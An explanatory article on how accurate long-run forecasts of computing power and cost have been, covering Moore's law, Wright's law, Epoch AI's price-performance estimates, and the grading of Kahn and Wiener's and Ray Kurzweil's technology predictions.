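# How reliable long-run forecasts of computing power and cost have been

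## What is being forecast, and why people rely on it

A long-run forecast of computing predicts how powerful or cheap computers will be several years or decades ahead. The best-known example dates from April 1965. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of electronic components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, and saw no reason for this to change in at least the next ten years. The most economical chips at the time had about 50 components. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast 65,000 by 1975.

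Most later forecasts have the same form. The forecaster finds a quantity that has grown by a steady percentage each year and assumes it will keep growing at that rate. To judge such a forecast, readers need to know which quantity is being forecast, because "computing power" can mean several things that grow at different rates.

### Chips, transistors and operations

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch whose on and off states stand for 1 and 0. In the early 1960s, engineers still built most circuits by wiring separate transistors and other parts together by hand, according to chip-printing specialist Chris Mack in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). A chip, or integrated circuit, combines the transistors and the wires between them on a single piece of silicon. Fairchild's first silicon chip, announced in 1961, had four transistors. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work,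 has 80 billion, and one online retailer listed it at $30,000 in 2023, according to *AI Chips Are Hot*.

AI programs consist mostly of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of numbers with a decimal point. One such operation is a FLOP. The EU's AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). A machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number of these operations it performs each second. Google's TPU 8t, an AI chip announced in 2026, reaches 12.6 petaFLOP/s, or 12.6 million billion operations a second, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Для обучения и инференса*, 2026).

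That speed applies to 4-bit numbers, which are very coarse. CSET's *AI Chips*, a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, says AI chips are fast partly because they do many identical calculations at once, and partly because they use less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to handle. Speeds in FLOP/s are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same kind of number.

### The four quantities

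**Components per chip** is the quantity with the longest record. Moore counted resistors, capacitors and diodes as well as transistors, and forecast the number per chip at which each component would cost least. That number is smaller than the most an engineer could fit. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, since they share the same silicon and packaging, but past some point the fuller chips fail so often that the cost per component rises again.

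**Speed** is the number of FLOP/s that a chip, or a whole data centre, can deliver. For decades smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so anyone who could forecast component counts could largely forecast speed too. Mack dates the end of this pattern to the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below 100 nanometres and began to leak current while switched off. Since then, forecasts of component counts have been a poor guide to speed.

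**Price-performance** is the computing speed that a dollar buys, usually adjusted for inflation. A $30,000 chip that ran at one petaFLOP/s would give about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

**Training compute** is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, not the rate at which they are performed. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip running steadily at one petaFLOP/s would take about 3,000 years to perform that many operations, and 100,000 such chips would take about twelve days.

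Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than chips have improved. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and multiplying that by the annual 1.49-fold improvement in price-performance gives 5.2. The figures cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a forecast of training compute is largely a forecast of how much companies will be willing to spend, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to engineering.

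### How steady growth adds up

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every three years grows about 10-fold. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, so the first grows by about one and a half orders of magnitude and the second by about one.

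| Years ahead | Doubling every two years | Doubling every three years | Faster result divided by slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 102 | 10 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 |

The two trends are growth of 41% and 26% a year. A forecaster with a few years of noisy data could easily mistake one for the other, and would then be wrong by a factor of three after ten years and a factor of ten after twenty. Even if the error in the growth rate stays the same, the error in the forecast level grows exponentially with the forecast horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

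Current AI forecasts have the same weakness, but more severely, because growth is faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the growth of training compute since 2010 at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year. Even the past rate is therefore uncertain, and over just five more years, fourfold growth would multiply today's level by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 8,000.

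### Moore's law and the experience curve

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. Moore first put the doubling time at one year. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, expected it to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, because designers had eliminated most of the wasted space between components and would have to rely on larger chips and finer lines. People have since used the name for claims about speed, price and energy use, some of which held up much longer than others.

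The experience curve, or Wright's law, is the rule that the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936. Solar panels are the standard modern example. Their price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling for four decades, from $106 to $0.38 per watt, according to Max Roser's *Learning curves* in Our World in Data.

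Moore's law and Wright's law can both describe the same falling price. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) write a general form of Moore's law as y = B·e^(−mt), where y is unit cost, t is time, and B and m are constants. Wright's law is y = B·x^(−w), where x is total production to date and w is a constant. If total production grows exponentially, as x = A·e^(gt), Wright's law takes the form of Moore's law with m = w·g. Production grew roughly this way in almost all of the 62 technologies they studied, so it is hard to tell from prices alone which rule applies.

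Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law, a surge in chip orders brings prices down sooner, whereas it has no effect under Moore's law. Anyone who buys more of a technology to make it cheaper is relying on Wright's law. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people have often treated the link between production and cost as causal and based policy on it.

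### Who relies on these forecasts

Chip makers were the first to use these forecasts and still use them the most systematically. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs from many separate firms, all ready at about the same time. Between 1998 and 2015, experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced a joint roadmap to coordinate this work. Its successor, which IEEE's *What is the IRDS™?* describes as a set of predictions, covers the next 15 years. The Belgian research centre imec publishes another roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that the 2026 edition runs to 2038 and tentatively schedules transistors stacked on top of one another for around 2033.

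Firms that plan around a forecast also help make it come true. Mack calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, kept going by companies that feared falling behind if they missed the next doubling. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" companies can rely on, and finds this odd because Moore changed the doubling time after ten years.

Governments came to these forecasts later, mainly through AI. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, forecast that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* found that total data centre capacity, of every kind, was on course for 4.9 gigawatts. The UK government's *Compute evidence annex* cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey in which British demand for AI computing rises from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much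 as 13.6 in 2035, or about 20% a year. A gigawatt measures electrical power, however, and the amount of calculation it supports depends on how efficient the chips are by then. Plans of this sort therefore also rely on a forecast of chip efficiency, which the headline number leaves out.

Compute growth also matters to regulators, because a law that applies to all models above a fixed amount of training compute will cover more models as compute grows. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

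AI researchers use compute forecasts to estimate when AI will gain abilities it does not yet have. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much training compute it would take to build transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra then modelled the probability that this much compute would be attainable in a given year. The resulting date can be wrong if the estimate of the compute needed is wrong, or if compute grows faster or slower than expected.

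*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a broader measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. The paper estimates that better hardware, more investment and better algorithms together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links growth in developers' research compute to growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, so that slower compute growth would delay gains in task length.

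People trust such work partly because of the history of chips. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Moore's law as a related case in which extending a trend worked reasonably well. The example is fair, but chip makers spent decades and a great deal of money keeping to the trend, so their success is weaker evidence for a forecast that no industry is working to meet.

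### Three claims about machine learning

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever drove it will keep working at the same rate. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by hand, might change that rate.

One claim is that **machine learning will raise computing power**, most simply by increasing demand. In *Scenario analyses for technological progress* (2014), Vipul Naik argued that consumers had nearly all the computing they wanted and that growth would come from companies with large amounts of data to analyse. The computation required by many learning methods grows at least in proportion to the amount of data, and sometimes with its square or cube. A reader objected that one can train on a small sample of the data. Naik replied that people who collect more data usually want a model with more adjustable numbers (parameters),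 and that for some standard methods the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Higher demand pays for more factories and, if Wright's law holds, leads to cheaper chips.

The other mechanism is design. Moore suggested in 1965 that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering. Chip designers have long depended on such software, so the historical trend already includes its benefits. Machine learning would raise the trend only if it added further benefits.

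Another claim is that **machine learning will lower the cost of computing** by making programs cheaper to run. A learning system may find a shorter way to do a calculation or make better use of idle processors. AI models can also become cheaper to run. The useful measure for them is the price at fixed performance, meaning the cost of having a model reach a set score on a set test. This price can fall even if chips do not improve, and even while total spending rises, as happens when people use much more computing because it is cheaper.

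The remaining claim is that **machine learning will improve the quality of data**, either by sorting existing material or by producing new material. *The next decades might be wild*, a speculative forecast of AI development, describes AI systems searching databases for the right examples to train on and generating data for other AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report attributes recent advances to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and higher-quality datasets. If better examples let a model reach the same score with fewer operations, then better data saves compute just as a better algorithm does. Producing and checking those examples also takes compute, which reduces the saving.

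## Deciding exactly what a forecast says

A claim such as "machine learning will lower the cost of computing" is too vague to score. It might be true of the price of buying chips but not of renting them, or true over two years but not over ten. The first step in judging a forecast is therefore to rewrite it as a statement with a quantity, a unit, a date and a data source for checking it.

A vague forecast such as "AI chips will keep getting cheaper" could be made precise as "In the last quarter of 2030, the average dollar spent on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, will buy at least 10 trillion bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI's chip sales data." Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16. Even readers who prefer another measure will be able to agree in 2031 on whether this forecast came true.

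Rewriting a forecast in this way means settling points the forecaster may have left open. These points can matter a lot, as they do for Moore's law.

### The many versions of Moore's law

Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), points out that Moore's 1975 revision changed the quantity being forecast as well as the doubling time. The earlier forecast concerned the chips with the cheapest components, and the revision concerned the most complex chips on the market. By 1979 Moore was calling the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips on his chart had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit allowed.

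Other people then applied the law to new quantities, first the power of a processor, then the power of a whole computer, and finally the computing that a dollar buys. They usually gave a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore said, "I never said 18 months." He traced the figure to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second). Tuomi doubts this explanation because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. Tom Halfhill's simpler explanation, in Microprocessor Report (2004), is that people split the difference between 12 and 24 months.

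| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the chip with the cheapest components (Moore, 1965) | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| Components on the most complex chip (Moore, 1975) | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Processor power, or computing per dollar (popular versions) | 18 months | 102-fold |

Whether Moore's law was right depends on which version is tested. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every two years from 1971 would have given 52 million, only 24% too high, while doubling every 18 months would have given 1.5 billion, about 35 times the actual number. The version about processor power was also inaccurate. Tuomi found that the number of instructions Intel's processors could carry out each second grew only about tenfold in the decade after 1971, and at about the same rate in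 the next.

The version about price was wrong for some years and arguably right for others. Under this version, prices halve every 18 months, which means they fall by 37% a year. Tuomi cites estimates by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989 and by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. That is too slow in the earlier period but fast enough in the later one. Tuomi rejects the law in both periods, but seems to have made an arithmetic error in the later one. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months, not the 24 months Tuomi gives, which is how long something growing by 41% a year takes to double. Even so, the law may not have held in the later period, because Tuomi also cites an estimate by Ariel Pakes that personal computer prices fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000.

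### Which chip, and how fast

The choice of chip can change which version of Moore's law looks more accurate. Halfhill started from Moore's 50 components in 1965 and projected forward to 2004 with doubling periods of 12, 18 and 24 months. The 12-month version gave 27.4 trillion transistors, far more than any chip had. The 18-month version gave 3.3 billion and the 24-month version 37 million. Intel's Pentium M had 170 million, so the 18-month version was 19 times too high and the 24-month version 4.6 times too low. But Intel's Itanium 2, which sold for $4,226, had 592 million. Against that chip, the 18-month version was less than 6 times too high and the 24-month version 16 times too low. Moore's original wording referred to the most economical chip, so it would have excluded the Itanium 2.

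Transistor counts can also jump without much change in what a processor does. In June 1998 Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A second version, released a couple of months later, had 19 million because Intel had added fast memory to the same piece of silicon.

Even the date assigned to a chip is open to choice. Tuomi notes that memory chips holding 16 kilobits were available in 1976 but could be dated to 1983 based on the number shipped. On a trend that doubles every two years, a seven-year difference changes the predicted value by a factor of 11. A forecaster who can choose between the two dates can make many different trends fit.

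A forecast of speed also has to specify whether it means peak or achieved speed. Manufacturers publish the peak, which a chip reaches only if it never has to wait for data. Epoch AI cites estimates that AI training achieves between 20% and 70% of the peak, and common supercomputer programs between 5% and 20%. Peak and achieved speed would grow at the same rate if this share stayed constant, but it may not, because the memory of AI chips has doubled in size only about every four years, while their speed has doubled every 2.3 years. Measured growth also depends on the job the computers do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

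Number format affects the measured level of performance even more. Nvidia's H100 runs about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, and about 30 times as fast on 8-bit whole numbers, partly because Nvidia designed it for the shorter formats. Growth rates differ little between formats, as long as each rate is measured in a single format. In Epoch AI's data on GPUs (graphics processing units, from which most AI chips descend), price-performance doubled every 2.3 years in 16-bit and every 2.5 years in 32-bit, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

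A series that switches to a shorter number format partway through includes a jump that chip makers cannot repeat for long. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that little or no room remains to shrink them further. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) avoids the jump by using 32-bit speed throughout, but this understates what current chips can do in AI work. Counting bit-operations is a compromise in which a chip's score stays the same if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

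### Whose price

Speed and price-performance, the speed that a dollar buys, are easy to confuse because both have risen for decades. Rahman (2024) estimated that the speed of machine learning hardware has grown 36% a year (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*) and that its price-performance has grown about 30% a year (*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*). Price-performance has grown more slowly because AI chips have become more expensive as well as faster. Over ten years, 36% a year gives 22-fold growth and 30% gives 14-fold.

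The answer also depends on whether the forecast is about the best chip, the average chip or the average dollar. Epoch AI calculated three doubling times from its data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

| GPUs included | Doubling time of price-performance | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 years | 17-fold |
| Those that researchers used for machine learning | 2.07 years | 28-fold |
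| Those with the most speed per dollar each month | 2.95 years | 10-fold |

Epoch AI considered about 2.5 years the most reliable figure. The faster rate for machine learning is based on only 26 GPUs, and it could simply mean that laboratories had started to spend more on better GPUs.

The same chip can also have several prices. Large buyers negotiate in private, so published prices are partly guesswork. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. For Google's chips, which were long available only to its own data centres and cloud customers, Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but the H100 price includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU figure includes none for Google.

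Many users rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. The median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is 29% above the transaction price of $2.74, and the gap equals almost eight months of progress if price-performance grows by 49% a year. Anyone forecasting rental prices therefore has to specify which index the forecast will be judged against.

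Rents can even move in the opposite direction from the long-run trend. According to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the rent for an H100 rose by 35% during 2026, and the rent for the newer H200 rose by 160%. A dollar therefore rented about a quarter less computing on an H100 than it had in January. A forecast that computing would become cheaper in 2026 could be wrong for renters but right for buyers of new chips.

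Adjusting for inflation makes less difference, but the difference compounds. Epoch AI currently puts growth at 49% a year after adjusting for inflation and 45% before. Over ten years, these rates give 54-fold and 41-fold growth.

### Two growth rates from Epoch AI

Epoch AI has changed its answer to these questions. An earlier version of its dashboard put the growth of AI chip performance per dollar at 37% a year, and Epoch AI now puts it at 49% a year since 2023. Over ten years, the older rate gives 23-fold growth and the newer one 54-fold.

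To get the newer rate, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

Chips that buyers spend more on therefore get more weight. The older rate probably comes from a method that Epoch AI applied to leading data-centre GPUs without using sales volumes.

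| | Older method | Current method |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Leading data-centre GPUs | 24 AI chips, including Google's and Amazon's |
| Weighting | None by sales | By spending in each quarter |
| Price | Release price, including an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server | Estimated purchase price without the server |
| Inflation | Producer price index, to October 2022 | Consumer price index, to late 2025 |
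| Date | When each GPU came out | When buyers bought the chips, 2023 to 2025 |

The newer rate describes what buyers got for their money better than the older one, but it rests on only 12 quarters, in which growth varied widely. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Over ten years, performance per dollar would grow less than twofold at the slower rate and about a thousandfold at the faster one.

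Most of the gain came from changes in what people bought. Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for the whole period, so the performance per dollar of a given Blackwell chip hardly changed during 2025. Yet Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that the average across all purchases rose by about 45% between the first and last quarters of that year. A small part of that rise came from the United States restricting exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April. The H20 offers about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average by about 9%. By the last quarter, it had disappeared from the figures.

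The estimated growth rate also depends on how the trend is fitted. Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to about 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. Those two points alone imply growth of about 40% a year. Epoch AI fits a curve to all 12 quarters and gets 49%, which is higher because performance per dollar was flat at first and then rose steeply.

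Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, or 22-fold to 159-fold over ten years. The older rate of 37% lies just inside this range, so the two estimates are consistent. The range may still be too narrow for a ten-year forecast, because it measures how well a curve fits these 12 quarters. They contain only one large change of chip generation, and the next could bring a bigger or smaller gain.

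A comparison over a longer period gives some support for 49% a year. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is a gain of 49% a year over nine years. But this compares only two chips, and the P100 lacked the special circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia has since added to its AI chips. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years, which is 32% a year or 16-fold in a decade. This slower rate is the safer starting point for a ten-year forecast because it is based on several generations of chips.

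The choice would determine whether the forecast about 2030 at the start of this section comes true. Growth of 49% a year would raise the figure from 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar at the end of 2025 to 10.3 trillion at the end of 2030, just above the forecast's 10 trillion. Growth of 37% would raise it to 6.8 trillion, and growth of 32% to 5.6 trillion.

### Questions to ask before scoring a forecast

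- What does the forecast count: components, operations per second, total operations, or the speed that a dollar buys?
- Does it mean peak speed or the speed that real programs achieve, and on what kind of work?
- Which number format does it use, and does the past data switch formats partway through?
- Does it cover the best chip, the average chip or the average dollar spent?
- Who pays the price: a retail customer, a bulk buyer, a renter, or a company that designs its own chips? Does the price include the server?
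- Which year's dollars does it use, and which price index?
- Does a percentage refer to a fall in price or to a rise in computing per dollar? A 41% fall in price is a 69% rise in computing per dollar.
- Which years does the trend cover, how many generations of chips do they include, and how much would the rate change if the trend started a year later?
- On what date does the forecast fall due, and does a chip count from its announcement, its first sale or its peak sales?
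- Which published source will settle the matter, and what happens if its publisher changes the method before then?

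## Collecting past forecasts and grading them fairly

Once readers know exactly what a forecast claims, they can ask how often similar forecasts came true. That is hard to answer because most old technology forecasts are in words, not numbers. A 1967 forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" gives no figure to compare with the outcome, so somebody has to decide whether it happened. Graders can disagree widely. Published success rates for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has forecast the future of computers since the 1980s, include 86%, 42% and 7%.

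### Choosing the forecasts

A grader should choose which forecasts to grade before looking at the outcomes, because people remember the forecasts that came true and forget the rest. Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" described networked home computers and something like a search engine, and readers still cite it as foresight. But a reader in the discussion of *Futurism's Track Record* objects that magazines printed so much science fiction that some story would fit almost any invention. Leinster's success is evidence about how well science fiction writers predict only if someone also counts the stories whose predictions failed.

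Forecasters can look accurate by advertising only their successes. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a group of well-known futurists in 2022, points out that someone who is right 4% of the time will have 20 successes to advertise after making 500 forecasts. The remedy is to grade all the forecasts in a fixed source, such as one book, or a random sample of them.

The grader also has to decide what counts as one forecast. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, counted this as two forecasts, and one volunteer grader marked the first false and the second true. Someone who counted it as a single forecast would have marked it false.

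Forecasts that depend on each other cause a similar problem. A forecaster could make one prediction that Moore's law will continue, or separate predictions for laptops, supercomputers and phones. The separate predictions would mostly succeed or fail together, so ten such successes are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones.

### Setting the rules and the baseline

Graders should also set the rules before they check the outcomes. The rules need to cover how late an event can happen and still count, whether every part of a forecast must come true, and what words like "common" and "routinely" mean. They also need to cover forecasts that something "may" happen, which Luu leaves out because no outcome could prove them wrong.

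Hindsight makes vague forecasts look better than they were, because loose wording seems to fit whatever happened, and it can make bold forecasts look worse, because the outcome now seems obvious. To guard against both errors, Armstrong told his volunteers that a forecast had to be clear enough that someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and that they should not mark it down for being obvious.

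Several people should grade each forecast without seeing one another's answers. Giving half of them the opposite statement is a useful check. If 60% of one group agree that a technology is common and 60% of the other group agree that it is not, the graders are too easily persuaded.

Even when forecasts are graded fairly, a success rate means little without a baseline. Suppose informed people at the time would have given 10 forecasts a 90% chance each and another 30 a 20% chance each. They would have expected 9 of the first group and 6 of the second to come true, or 15 out of 40. A forecaster who called all 40 likely and got 15 right was overconfident and showed no special foresight. One who got 25 right knew something others did not. Hardly anyone collected such opinions at the time, so most studies of verbal forecasts have no baseline.

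### The 100 forecasts in "The Year 2000"

*The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the whole list independently. They used a five-point scale:

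1. a remarkable forecast that came true
2. a good forecast that came true
3. not yet
4. wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight grades and counted a forecast as right if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed, including about 80% of those in computers and communication but less than half in every other field.

Grading the complete list avoids counting only the successes people remember, but averaging the grades can fail a forecast that half the panel thought remarkable. If four experts gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 4, the average would be 2.5 and the forecast would fail. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that averaging such grades is technically improper but doubts that it changed the overall result much. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted.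 They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Muehlhauser also checked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. The two forecasters wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. They may have meant that they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought each of those had a good chance.

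Muehlhauser settles on the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have given each of the 100 innovations on the main list a chance above 83%. On that reading, Kahn and Wiener expected more than 83 successes and got about 45. For comparison, when untrained people say they are 90% sure of an answer to a medium or hard general knowledge question, they are right 70% to 80% of the time.

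Kahn and Wiener said their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks hundreds of its statements still read most naturally as predictions, but adds that without a poll of experts from 1967, nobody can tell how hard they were to make.

### Why Kurzweil's grades range from 86% to 7%

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later years, and several people have graded them.

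| Grading | Forecasts graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 78% correct, another 8% "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% of grades true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia, 2013 | 171 for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 12% of grades true, 52% false |
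| Luu, 2022 | 59 for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% right |

The two groups of volunteers in 2013 graded the same list, except that Youtopia's copy lacked one forecast. Kurzweil and Armstrong counted different numbers of forecasts for 2009 because they divided the text differently. Kurzweil once counted 108. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he marked 89 of those "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total.

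**Lateness** explains part of the gap. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) calls a forecast "essentially correct" if it is likely to come true within a year or two. Kurzweil argues that critics expected these things decades later or never, so a small delay still supports his view of the future over theirs. That is reasonable for a new kind of product but less reasonable for a forecast of computing speed. Such a forecast will come true eventually as long as computers keep getting faster, so the date is most of what the forecaster is claiming. Armstrong allowed two extra years, to the end of 2011, for every forecast.

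**Vague words** matter more. Kurzweil often accepts a forecast because the product exists. He marks as correct a forecast that computers would routinely include cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces, while noting that face recognition systems were not yet widely used. He also accepts a forecast that cables were "disappearing", since wireless devices were spreading, but Luu rejects it because cables were still everywhere in 2022.

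**Forecasts with several parts** widen the gap further. Kurzweil forecast that computers would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to books. He marks this "essentially correct", whereas Luu marks it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. Luu's rule is logical, since a forecast that joins four claims with "and" is true only if all four are. But it gives no credit for being mostly right and penalises forecasters for adding detail.

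Luu's choice of list also lowers the figure. Luu used a bulleted list on Wikipedia that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Many of its forecasts were for 2019, and Kurzweil's 20-year forecasts did much worse than his 10-year ones. Luu was also grading other people's summaries of the forecasts rather than Kurzweil's own words. Of the 59 forecasts Luu graded, 4 were right. Counting three more that Luu considers arguable as right makes it 7 out of 62, or 11%.

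The two groups of volunteers had nearly the same instructions but produced different success rates, which shows how much grading depends on judgement. Armstrong's nine volunteers gave 531 grades and worked through the forecasts in random order. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which forecasts to grade, and most forecasts received only one grade. Their grades produced a success rate 12 percentage points lower. Their instructions left out, among other things, a reminder to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so a few may have marked a true statement false because the one before it was false.

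The results also depend on how the grades are combined. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers gave Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 a total of 3,078 grades, 12% of which were "true". Luu objects that volunteers skipped questions, so adding up all the grades gives some forecasts more weight than others. Luu prefers to average the grades for each forecast, which Armstrong published in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*. On a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, only 3 of the 105 forecasts average close enough to 1 to count as true.

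But averaging also pulls forecasts on which graders disagree towards the middle of the scale. It counts only 32 of the 105 forecasts (30%) as false, although 52% of all the grades were "false". If each forecast instead takes its most common grade, 14 (13%) are true. The data therefore support a figure of 3% to 13% for forecasts that were plainly true, well below the results for 2009.

### One computer forecast under two sets of rules

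Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 "a $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second". This wording doesn't specify what counts as a calculation or whether the speed is peak or achieved.

Kurzweil counts any computer a buyer could assemble for $1,000 and rates it by its peak speed. He allows $100 for the motherboard, $300 for the other parts and up to $600 for a graphics card. Nvidia's GTX 280 card cost about $500 and had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion FLOP/s. That is about a trillion, so Kurzweil marks the forecast correct.

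Luu calls the forecast "technically true" but marks it "undefined", because peak operations are a poor measure of a computer's performance unless the forecaster specifies the kind of calculation. Luu therefore excludes it from the total. If Luu had accepted it as true, the score would have been 5 out of 60, or 8%.

Luu has a point. A graphics card comes near its peak speed only on work that it can split into many identical calculations, and most programs in 2009 ran on the main processor. Kurzweil puts the step-by-step computing speed of typical business PCs at "usually over two billion operations per second". A chip with four such processors would perform about 8 billion, less than a hundredth of the trillion forecast. Instructions that handle several numbers at once would raise this, but not close to a trillion. A grader who had specified that the forecast meant speed on ordinary programs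 would have marked it false.

But leaving out undefined forecasts can remove failures as well as successes. Luu also gives no verdict on Kurzweil's forecast that in 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, which fails on any common definition. By Epoch AI's figures, even at the end of 2025 AI chips delivered less than a fifth of the forecast speed per dollar, after adjusting for inflation and counting very coarse 4-bit operations. Luu's 7% therefore includes no verdict on either forecast of what a given sum would buy.

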